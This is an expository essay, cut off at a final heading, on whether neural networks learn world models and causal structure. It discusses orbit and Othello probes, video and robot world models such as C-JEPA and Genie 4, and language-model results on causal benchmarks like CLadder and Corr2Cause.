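Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also covers problems that Kepler's ellipses don't. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. This method tests how the network generalises when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activity.

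A simpler world shows the idea. A counter starts at the first of five positions on a line. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it at position 2. If a network has learned to represent position, then anything new it learns about the first sequence should carry over to the second. In general, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a network to predict sequences from the world, such as the coordinates of planets.
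2. Choose the law to test for, and list the quantities that make up the state of the world according to that law. For Newton's law, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
3. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state. For the planets, each answer was a randomly weighted sum of those quantities.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task, and record its answers for new sequences.
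5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.
6. Check whether sequences with similar states get similar answers across all the tasks, while sequences with different states get different ones. Compare the result with that of a model that receives the state directly.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. But it did badly on the inductive bias probe, often giving similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with similar states.

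They then fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions of the strength of the force. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple model that was given the true state.

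The results for Othello are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on Othello games was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when both were then trained to judge which player had more discs, the pretrained network was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one without pretraining. The pretrained network had evidently learned something about the board that the first two scores didn't measure. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to group boards with the same legal moves, which would lower its score for telling boards apart.

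The most direct objection to the method is that fine-tuning changes the network under test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found the same failure after fine-tuning. But when they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activity, the probe could predict the force fairly accurately. The table gives their results on 50 sets of orbits unlike those used in training.

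| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions alone | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance, but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since the star had the same mass in every fine-tuning example. This criticism is fair for the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. But it doesn't explain the five nonsensical laws, because for those Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on solar systems whose stars had many different masses.

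Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. For a simulated supernova, which the networks had failed to predict well, linear probes could hardly recover the energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

The frozen probe is good evidence that the network contained information about force. It doesn't show whether the network would use that information in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test. Fine-tuning the orbit network, the ordinary way to adapt it, may still produce nonsense.

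*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close in space. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its representation. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

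Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding noise to the past positions to make the networks robust to their own errors. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

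Newton's laws explain why two positions favour force. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions has to work out something close to that last term in order to predict well. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

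The networks that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because noise in any one position affects them less. But if an asteroid nudged the planet into a new orbit, most of the 100 positions they use would come from the old orbit, while the last two positions would soon be enough to predict the new path. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks based on force would do better in unfamiliar situations, though they call this speculation. Neither kind of network could have learned what would happen if the sun became heavier, since the sun had the same mass in all their training data.

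Other changes to training can also help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but also trained the network to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts of the planet's position improved, even though it didn't use the part that predicted angular momentum to make them. But they also found that reading a physical quantity more accurately, or estimating acceleration better, doesn't necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

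### Causes in the network and causes in the world

Experiments that edit a network's activity can support the claim that a representation inside the network causes its output. They can also support a different claim, that the network correctly represents what causes what in the world. The first claim is easy to mistake for the second because both involve interventions.

Suppose a network has learned to forecast storms from the clerk's records, and a researcher finds the activity that represents a falling barometer. Switching this activity on raises the forecast chance of a storm from 26% to 74%. This is excellent evidence that the network's representation of the barometer causes its forecast, but it is not evidence that barometers cause storms, because if the pressure model is true, the edit has only reproduced the network's mistake.

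To support the second claim, a researcher has to compare an edit inside the network with the matching intervention in the world. In the storm example they disagree, because the edit gives 74% and a push gives 50%. In Othello they agree, because turning over a disc on a real board changes the legal moves the same way the edit changes the predictions. The Manhattan street test similarly compares where a turn leads on the real map with where it leads in the network's activity. Researchers can make these comparisons only if they know the world's rules, which is why such small worlds are useful.

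These successes cover a narrow range of causal knowledge. In Othello the list of moves determines the whole board, and in Manhattan the starting point and the turns determine the taxi's position. Neither world has a hidden common cause. A network could therefore pass both tests and still classify a useful drug as harmful based on a hospital's log.

Richens and colleagues' charge of circularity also applies to these edits. Inferring a world model from a network's response to them seems to require assuming that the network behaves sensibly in states it would never have reached by itself, which is close to assuming that it has a world model.

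Researchers can measure the network's response instead of assuming it. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board independently of the network, and the network could have got them wrong. If it had only memorised transcripts, it would not be expected to predict the right moves for a board that no game can produce. In the Manhattan test, the correct intersection did not rank first for 23% of streets, so these tests can fail.

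The reply is weaker when an edit doesn't work. A researcher can then say that the edit missed the real representation and try another layer or direction, much as a defender of the needle model could say that every failed push had disturbed something else. With enough attempts, some edit will probably work by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the edit on one set of cases and testing it on another. The success rate also depends on how strictly they count successes. The teleportation test in Manhattan worked for 99.3% of the intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could test, but they counted an intersection as a success if the edit worked in at least one suitable scene.

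## Video and robot world models under physical tests

Ordinary video doesn't list actions, unlike an Othello transcript, which lists every move, or a taxi's record, which lists every turn. A video might show a hand near a mug and then the mug on the floor, but not how hard the hand pushed or why. Engineers still want to train world models on video because there is far more of it than data from robots' own actions.

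### A place for the action

An action-free video model predicts the next frame from past frames alone. An action-conditioned model also receives the action:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

Suppose that in clips of a hand near a mug, the hand pushes the mug 30% of the time, 90% of pushes knock it off the table, and the mug never falls otherwise. An action-free model correctly predicts a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance of falling, but this averages over what people tend to do, and the model has no input for the push. An action-conditioned model predicts 90% with a push and 0% without one, so a planner can use it to compare the two actions. These predictions give the true effects of pushing if whoever acted in the training data chose their actions using only information the model can also see.

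A robot's log includes its motor commands, but engineers have to infer the actions in other video. The first version of Genie, a Google DeepMind model from early 2024, learned interactive environments from video without action labels, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). One of its networks compressed the difference between the frames before and after each change into a short code, which served as the action.

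A code of this kind depends on the outcome as well as the action. Suppose a video game player flips a coin to decide whether to push a ball left or right. The ball moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, and otherwise a gust of wind sends it the other way. If the video shows only the ball, the inferred code is just the direction the ball moved. The model learns that "left" always moves the ball left, although a real push to the left does so only 75% of the time.

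Recorded commands avoid this problem, but the people who gave them may have seen more than the camera recorded. Hugging Face's *vjepa2-hwm*, a developer's notes on a world model for a robot arm, describes training on 21,247 episodes using images from a single outside camera. The people steering the arm could look at the objects from other angles. If a mug's handle is out of the camera's view, an operator who can see it will reach for the correct side, and the grasp will succeed. A model trained on the camera's images may learn that reaching for either side works, like the imitator that expected a prize in whichever box it opened.

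Those episodes were also all successes. Suppose a weak grip drops the object in 40% of attempts. If someone removes the failures from the log, every weak grip left in it holds, so the model learns that a weak grip is as good as a firm one. Choosing the grip at random wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it comes from selecting episodes by outcome.

### Laws or similar cases

A video model may not learn the physical law behind its training videos, even when no relevant variable is hidden. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Bingyi Kang, Yang Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated objects that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell in a curve. The simulator chose the starting speeds at random, so confounding could not explain any errors. Given the first few frames, the generators continued the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and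 sizes were inside the training range. They did badly outside that range, and larger networks and more data did not help.

Kang and colleagues concluded from the errors that the generators imitated the most similar training case instead of applying a rule, and that they matched cases by colour first, then size, speed and shape. For example, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. Another, trained only on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction.

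The generators coped better with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of scene types in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically abnormal videos for unfamiliar scene types fell from 67% to 10%. This makes their failure at unfamiliar speeds less serious for large systems, since a generator trained on a vast amount of video has seen balls at every ordinary speed. The failure matters more for planning, because a planner may try actions that nobody in the videos would have taken. The networks in the orbit study also forecast familiar motion well without reliably applying the law behind it.

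Benchmarks of physical realism use filmed events instead of simulations. Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025, gives a model the start of a real event and compares the model's continuation with the rest of the recording. A score of 100 means that the two agree as well as two recordings of the same event do. The best model at the time scored about 30, but that result is too old to describe current systems. Even a perfect score would measure only forecasting, because nobody interferes with the event.

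### Hiding whole objects

Objects in a video collide in only a few frames. A network that continues every object's path as before is therefore right most of the time, and it learns little about collisions. Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-JEPA*, describe a way to block this shortcut. Their model, C-JEPA, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the future instead of its pixels. Training works as follows:

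1. An encoder, trained beforehand, turns each frame into a few "slots" of 128 numbers each. Ideally, each slot describes one object, with one slot left for the background.
2. The training program picks some objects at random and hides them throughout a short history, except in the earliest frame, which shows the predictor which objects are missing.
3. The predictor, a transformer, receives the other objects and, in robot tasks, the robot's actions. It fills in the hidden objects' past and predicts every object's future.
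4. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted slots and the real ones.

After training, the predictor sees the whole history and predicts only the future.

Suppose a white ball rolls towards a red one and bounces back. If the red ball is hidden, the network can't extrapolate that ball's path and must infer from the white ball's bounce where the red ball was and which way it went.

Nam and colleagues tested this on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. The questions are about what the video shows (descriptive), what happens next (predictive), why something happened (explanatory), and what would have happened under a change, such as removing the cylinder (counterfactual). The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with two encoders, VideoSAUR and SAVi.

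| Type of question | VideoSAUR, none hidden | VideoSAUR, four hidden | SAVi, none hidden | SAVi, two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 89.6 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Predictive | 75.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| Explanatory | 80.6 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 87.3 |
| Counterfactual | 47.7 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 60.2 |

The networks in each pair of columns have the same design, so the gains come from hiding objects in training. Scores on counterfactual questions rose most, by 21 and 19 percentage points. These gains are large partly because each counterfactual question has several answer options and the network must judge all of them correctly. When each option was scored separately, the gain with VideoSAUR was 9 points. With SAVi, hiding four objects instead of two cut the counterfactual score to 34.1%, worse than hiding none. An earlier model, OCVP-Seq, which handles objects' own motion separately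 from their interactions, had already reached 56.1% with SAVi.

C-JEPA extends each video from 128 frames to 160, and a second network, ALOE, trained on questions with known answers, uses the result to answer the questions. C-JEPA is never rerun with the cylinder removed from its input. The scores are therefore good evidence that C-JEPA's representations contain information about interactions that ALOE can use, but weaker evidence that C-JEPA could simulate the alternative course of events, because ALOE's training answers came from a simulator that could do so.

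The planning test is more direct and uses Push-T, the block-pushing task on which planners with similar probe scores had performed very differently. The planner samples 300 series of actions and has C-JEPA predict where each would leave the block. It then keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal, samples new series similar to them, and repeats this 30 times. If C-JEPA is badly wrong about the effects of pushes, the block ends up in the wrong place.

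Planning succeeded 88.7% of the time with C-JEPA, compared with 76.0% for the same design without hidden objects. DINO-WM, a model that represents each frame as 196 image patches instead of a few objects, did slightly better at 91.3%. But C-JEPA's input was about 1% as large, and evaluating 50 attempts took 673 seconds with C-JEPA, compared with 5,763 seconds with DINO-WM.

Neither test makes C-JEPA causal in Pearl's sense, and Nam and colleagues don't claim that it is. They use "causal" for predictive dependencies that run from past to future and stay stable when objects are hidden, and explicitly not for "claims of causal identifiability". They prove that the best predictor fills in a hidden object with its average value given everything still visible:

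ẑᵢ = E[zᵢ | everything except object i's history]

To predict an object, the predictor needs a smallest sufficient set of the visible variables, called the object's influence neighbourhood. This set can include the object's causes, its effects, and variables that merely share a hidden cause with it.

If somebody moves a magnet under a table, two steel balls on top will follow it. A network trained with one ball hidden will learn to infer its position from the other, even though pushing one ball by hand would not move the other. Hiding a variable is therefore different from intervening on it, because hiding changes only what the network can see. Nam and colleagues leave it to future work to compare the neighbourhoods with known causal graphs.

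### Changing part of a frame

An action-free model has no input for an action, but an experimenter can still alter the frames. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, built a system around this idea. Its cycle has three steps:

1. Train a network, Ψ, to predict any patch of a video from any selection of other patches. Each patch in the input comes with a pointer to its place and time, so the patches can come in any order.
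2. Give Ψ a frame with a hypothetical change, and compare its prediction with the one for the unchanged frame. The difference reveals some structure in the scene.
3. Turn that structure into new tokens, mix them into the training data, and continue training the same network.

To find out which pixels belong to one object, for instance, the experimenter supplies a photograph of a desk and a few patches of an imagined next frame, in which the corner of a book has moved. Ψ fills in the rest of that frame. The pixels that Ψ moves with the corner probably belong to the book. To track a point from one frame to the next, the experimenter adds a small mark to the first frame and checks where it appears in the predicted second frame. To estimate depth, the experimenter has Ψ predict the scene from a slightly different viewpoint, because near things shift across the picture more than distant ones.

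Ψ gives a probability for each possible content of a patch rather than a single best guess, which makes the comparisons sharper. If the book could slide left or right, the average of the two futures is a blur in which no clear edge has moved. Ψ can instead sample one future or the other.

Kotar and colleagues trained Ψ on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video. The point tracks, depth estimates and object outlines they extracted were as good as or better than those of earlier comparable methods. The third step turns these structures into controls, so a user can specify how an object should move and Ψ generates the matching frames.

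They describe the second step as causal inference, but as with edits inside a network, the change in the prediction may not match what would happen in the world. When an experimenter supplies a patch showing movement, Ψ treats it as an observation. Two cars waiting at a traffic light outside the picture usually set off together, so a perfect predictor that receives a patch showing that one has moved should predict that the other has moved too, even though towing the first car away would leave the second standing. For the book, observing a movement and causing it lead to the same prediction, because its parts move together however the movement starts. That is probably why the method is so good at finding objects, but it may not be as good at predicting how pushing an object affects the things around it.

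### From the next step to a distant goal

Even a model that receives actions and predicts well over a few steps may not be enough for planning toward distant goals. In *LeMario*, a personal project, Bai (2026) copied LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small JEPA, and trained it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead on unseen episodes better than strong baselines did, and its predictions depended on the actions. A planner using the model moved Mario to within two and five pixels of nearby goals. But when Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario couldn't reliably jump over the first big obstacle.

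Mario did reach the nearby goals, so the tests of prediction were not wrong. A distant goal is harder for both the model and the search. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of going seriously wrong, a 25-step plan has a 60% chance of avoiding a serious error, and a 100-step plan has a 13% chance. The number of possible plans also grows with every step, and a planner that looks for frames resembling the goal assigns no value to a detour.

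H-JEPA, a model from October 2026, stacks several JEPAs so that it needs fewer steps. Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA design, outlined the hierarchical version in 2022. According to DoNews' *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), a Chinese column on the model, each level has its own predictor and its own encoders for observations and actions. Higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. During planning, the top level chooses a rough future state, the level below treats it as a goal and refines it, and the lowest level chooses the movements. One test was Visual AntMaze, a maze task in which the single-level model LeWM succeeds only 18% of the time.

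LeCun's company, AMI Labs, argues for predicting representations instead of pictures on the grounds that much of the data from real sensors is unpredictable. A robot crossing a park needs to know where the path goes, but predicting the movement of every leaf would not help it. However, the representation could also leave out something that an action can change.

The largest measured gains of that month came from another JEPA. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that its model raised the success rate of planning from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32 times faster. Better predictions of what actions do may explain only part of these gains. LeWAM also learns to propose actions, and the planner uses the predictions to choose among the proposals. Good proposals would raise the success rate even if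 the predictions were no better than before.

### Generated worlds that respond

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest world model on 27 October. The model generates a scene with sound in real time, and a user can move through the scene and change it by typing, to add rain or a character, for instance. In its predecessor, Genie 3, each new frame depended on up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. DeepMind also put an agent called SIMA into Genie 3's worlds, and the worlds responded to its actions without any information about the agent's goals.

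A simulated world that responds to actions allows interventions, but testing is needed to show whether it responds as the real world would. The launch of Genie 4 provided little evidence of this. Google DeepMind's page for the model, *Genie 4*, shows colliding objects, flowing water and what the company calls "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". In *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, Popular AI (2026) objects that these examples came without a reproducible benchmark comparing predicted movements with measured ones. A model that shows a watermelon bursting convincingly in one clip might also show it bursting after a tap that should only have rolled it over.

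According to the page, objects and details can drift, especially in longer sessions, and continuous interaction is limited to about a minute. Popular AI collected examples that viewers found in the launch footage, including a castle tower that changed from square to round. These are casual observations, but drift can affect cause and effect as well as appearance. If somebody locks a door, walks away and comes back to find it open, the model has lost the effect of an action. Popular AI suggests repeating one collision under changed conditions, and hiding an object behind a wall to check whether it is still there later. Comparing many such runs with recordings of real objects would measure how closely the model matches real physical behavior, which the demonstrations don't establish.

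The demonstration closest to robotics shows a humanoid robot playing checkers. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, wrote a detailed plan, and Genie 4 received the plan's steps as captions while generating the scene. This tests whether Genie 4 can depict a move described in text. A robot's controller, however, sends commands to motors, and would need a prediction of whether a particular command lifts the piece or knocks other pieces onto the floor.

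Typed events raise a similar problem. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3* presents them as a way to "model counterfactuals". In Pearl's terms, typing "it starts to rain" is an intervention on an invented world rather than a counterfactual, because there is no actual event whose circumstances the model has to preserve. The typed text may also include the effect along with the cause. If a user types "The rope snaps and the chandelier falls", the model only has to draw the fall.

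If the user types only "the rope snaps" and the chandelier falls, that is better evidence of causal knowledge than if the prompt had mentioned the fall. But the knowledge may not be Genie 4's, because other Gemini models interpret the prompts and plan what happens next, and one of them may have added the fall. This matters for research on what models can learn from video, since some of the physics on the screen may have been learned from text.

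## Written causal questions put to language models

A language model can learn some physics from text alone, because people write about things like what happens when ropes snap. Researchers mostly test how much language models know about causes by asking them written questions. A model can answer such a question by remembering a fact, by applying a rule to a causal graph given in the question, or by inferring the causes from evidence. A model that is good at remembering may be bad at inferring, so it matters which ability a test requires.

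### Remembering, calculating and inferring

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of whether altitude affects air temperature or the reverse to distinguish two ways of learning a causal fact. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many towns and infer from the data that altitude affects temperature. A language model can get the same answer from an encyclopaedia article in its training data. A correct answer therefore shows that the model has the fact, but not that it could have discovered it.

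If a question states the causal graph, answering it requires no outside facts. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses templates such as this one, reworded here: X causes V1, and V1 causes V2. V3 is the joint effect of V1 and V2, and V4 is the effect of V3. V5 is the joint effect of X and V4, and Y is the effect of V5. If neither X nor V3 occurs, does Y? Without V3 there is no V4, so V5 has neither of its causes, and Y doesn't occur. The test uses made-up words such as "Ziklo" instead of letters, so that a model can't rely on facts it learned in training.

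Each item in Corr2Cause, a test by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, lists which variables correlate and which are independent, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim holds in every causal graph that fits the list. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) discuss an item with five variables, A to E, and no hidden ones. A and B are independent, and B and D are independent given A and C. C stays dependent on A, B and D, and A stays dependent on D, whichever of the other variables are conditioned on, so each of those pairs has a direct link. The model has to decide whether A and C must have a common effect.

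1. C has direct links with A and B, which are independent of each other. If C caused either of them, they would correlate, so both arrows point into C.
2. If D affected C, knowing C would create a correlation between B and D. But B and D are independent given A and C, so C must affect D.
3. If D affected A, the arrows from D to A, A to C and C to D would form a loop. So A affects D.

D is therefore a common effect of A and C in every graph that fits, and the answer is yes.

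### Causal parrots

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT models were good at naming the cause in familiar pairs of variables without being given any data. *Causals* (2026) describes the method as using knowledge from training to propose relationships between variables described to the models. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that the GPT models also beat earlier methods on CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions. But a typical CRASS item has a single premise and asks what would have happened without it.

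Jin and colleagues got much worse results that year on Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 synthetic examples. The models of the time did little better than chance. Jin and colleagues also built CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that each CLadder question contains the causal graph and all the necessary numbers, so it tests whether a model can carry out a calculation. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

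These results don't conflict if the models could recall causes but not infer them. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) took roughly this view in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*. They thought models could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like several experts combined, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge satisfactorily.

Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are not causal at all. They conjectured that a model gives the right answer to a causal question only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it gave the lowest training error. They tested this partly with questions about chains of up to ten variables, such as "A causes B and B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% of these questions correctly, and Meta's OPT 20%. When given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got all of them right, although it might only have been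 copying the form of the examples. GPT-4 got them all right without examples. Zečević and colleagues suggested that it might have trained on their questions, which were already online, but said they couldn't prove it.

They also asked about chains of invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly after worked examples. It can't have learned from an encyclopaedia that Quabs cause Wahrgs. A model that can apply a general rule about chains to things it has never read about is doing more than reciting facts, even if the rule itself was in its training data, as a defender of the parrot view can argue. The original conjecture is also hard to refute, because Zečević and colleagues concede that checking its claims about the training data is practically infeasible. Someone who holds it can attribute any success to a text that nobody has found.

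### Is text observational data?

The causal hierarchy theorem seems to support the parrot view, because it rules out learning the effects of interventions from observation alone, and pretraining on text is passive observation. But Zečević and colleagues themselves point out a "loop hole", since the observed text may include statements of the missing causal assumptions.

Their example is the correlation between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has, which probably exists because rich countries have more of both. In a simple version, each country flips three fair coins, for wealth, chocolate and laureates. It eats a lot of chocolate if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and it has many laureates if the wealth and laureate coins both do. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Nobody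 could tell from records of chocolate and laureates alone what would happen if every country ate a lot of chocolate. But someone who also reads that wealth causes both, and that chocolate has no effect on laureates, can work out that a quarter of countries would still have many laureates.

Whether text is observational therefore depends on what one wants to learn from it. It is purely observational data about which words follow which, because the model didn't choose what people wrote. But text about drugs or barometers mixes observations, experiments, instructions and opinions, so a reader can, like the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, learn the results of interventions without carrying any out.

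Text is still a poor substitute for records of experiments. It contains false causal claims, which a model learns along with the true ones, and people may write more often about repairs that worked than about repairs that didn't. Zhao and colleagues describe an evaluation in which GPT models tended to identify causes where there were none, possibly because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events were unrelated. Text also cannot reveal a hidden common cause if nobody who wrote about the subject knew of it or ran an experiment that would have ruled it out.

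Zečević and colleagues also argue that learning a causal fact from measurements counts as understanding it, but reading it does not. This standard seems too strict, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from somebody else. A better test is whether the reader can use the fact to answer a new question.

*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) proposes an account of how language models extract causal structure from text. Pietsch thinks neither Pearl's framework nor its main rival explains this. In his view, training a language model amounts to "variational induction", whose main tool is the method of difference. This method tests whether the outcome changes when one circumstance varies and the others stay the same. For a language model, the circumstances are the words so far and the outcome is the next word.

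Suppose many gardeners have written sentences like "She watered the seedlings and kept them in the light, and they grew." Changing "light" to "dark" changes how such sentences usually end, but changing "she" to "he" doesn't. With enough text from enough different contexts, the network can learn which words affect the ending. Pietsch compares this to an experimenter varying one condition at a time, and argues that the structure the network learns matches the world if the training text is adequately chosen.

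That condition is demanding because the text may leave out the circumstances that need to stay the same. If a hospital's notes don't mention how ill the patients were, for example, the method can make a useful drug look harmful. Pietsch's account helps explain how a model could learn from varied reports of experiments, but the hierarchy theorem still applies.

### A test near its ceiling

The best language models now come close to a perfect score on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's software to generate 9,866 new questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it could reason before answering, and the newer GPT-5.6-sol answered 93.5%. Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as a question's length, its first two probabilities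 and whether it contained the word "increase". The random forest still scored 86.8%.

The forest does well because the answer can often be predicted from the wording. Many questions about interventions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers is correct if there is no confounding. But in CLadder, comparing the first two numbers also works for questions with as many as seven numbers, so a model can score well without checking for confounding. Collider bias is a correlation that appears between independent causes when one looks only at cases with the same effect. For questions about it, the answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not".

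Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from published copies of the test.

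The scores by question type suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In the table, a deterministic counterfactual is a question about what would have happened in a system without randomness.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6-sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
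| Collider bias | 100% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

If the GPT models had memorised the pattern in the collider questions, they should have got them all right, as the forest did. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than chance, so its shortcuts can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 94%. The deletion results are also weaker evidence than they look, because some answers can be guessed without all the numbers. Suppose the answer depends on which of two numbers is larger, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one can guess correctly 75% of the time by assuming it is the larger if it is above one half and the smaller if it is below. When all the numbers are missing, common sense about the story may help.

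A high score on CLadder is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning for the question types that the forest can answer. It is better evidence for the other types, but even there it shows only that a model can calculate with a graph it is given.

Clarke and colleagues' other evidence comes from CounterBench, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%, no better than chance. That result is inconclusive, because the much older GPT-4o scored 89.4% on the same test in 2025. Chen and colleagues had guided it through the three-step computation of a counterfactual and a final check, and without that guidance it scored 52.8%. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference scored 97.75% on a sample of the questions, after practice examples and detailed guidelines. The prompt in the GPT-5.5 test required a one-word answer. In ordinary English, "X causes Y" leaves open whether something else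 could also cause Y, but the test's equations don't. The newer models may have scored poorly because they missed this convention, rather than because they reasoned badly.

### From correlations to a graph

Language models also do much better on Corr2Cause now. Sun and colleagues gave several of them instructions for a standard method of inferring graphs from independencies. With these instructions, GPT-5.4-mini got 95.6% of the answers right, but a model that always answered "no" would get 84.5%, because only 180 of the 1,162 test items have the answer "yes". Sun and colleagues therefore mainly report F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" items that it finds. The scale runs from 0, which a model would get by always answering "no", to 100 for a perfect model.

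| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | F1, direct answer | F1, graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.8% | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.6% | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.7% | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95.6% | 85.4 | 88.6 |

The last column shows the results when the models had to write down the graph in a fixed format before answering. Without this step, Qwen3.5-27B produced 47,000 characters of reasoning on the five-variable item above, lost the link between A and D, and answered "no". When it wrote down the graph first, it found the common effect.

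To check that the model used its graph, Sun and colleagues hid the list of correlations and replaced the graph with one that implied the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 90% of cases. Giving it correct graphs removed most of its remaining errors, so its main difficulty was building the graph.

An older worry about Corr2Cause was that models might learn patterns specific to the benchmark instead of learning causal reasoning. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned on it scored well but failed when the variables were renamed. In a single run, renaming lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score for direct answers only slightly, from 73.0 to 72.3. *C²P* (Bagheri and Alinejad, 2024) found that guiding GPT-4 Turbo through causal reasoning in stages improved its accuracy on synthetic problems by more than 30%.

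Passing Corr2Cause under these conditions shows that a model can follow a long procedure for causal inference. It doesn't show that the model would have thought of the procedure itself or could use it on real measurements, which don't come with a list of exact independencies or a guarantee that no variables are hidden.

### Questions with more than one good answer

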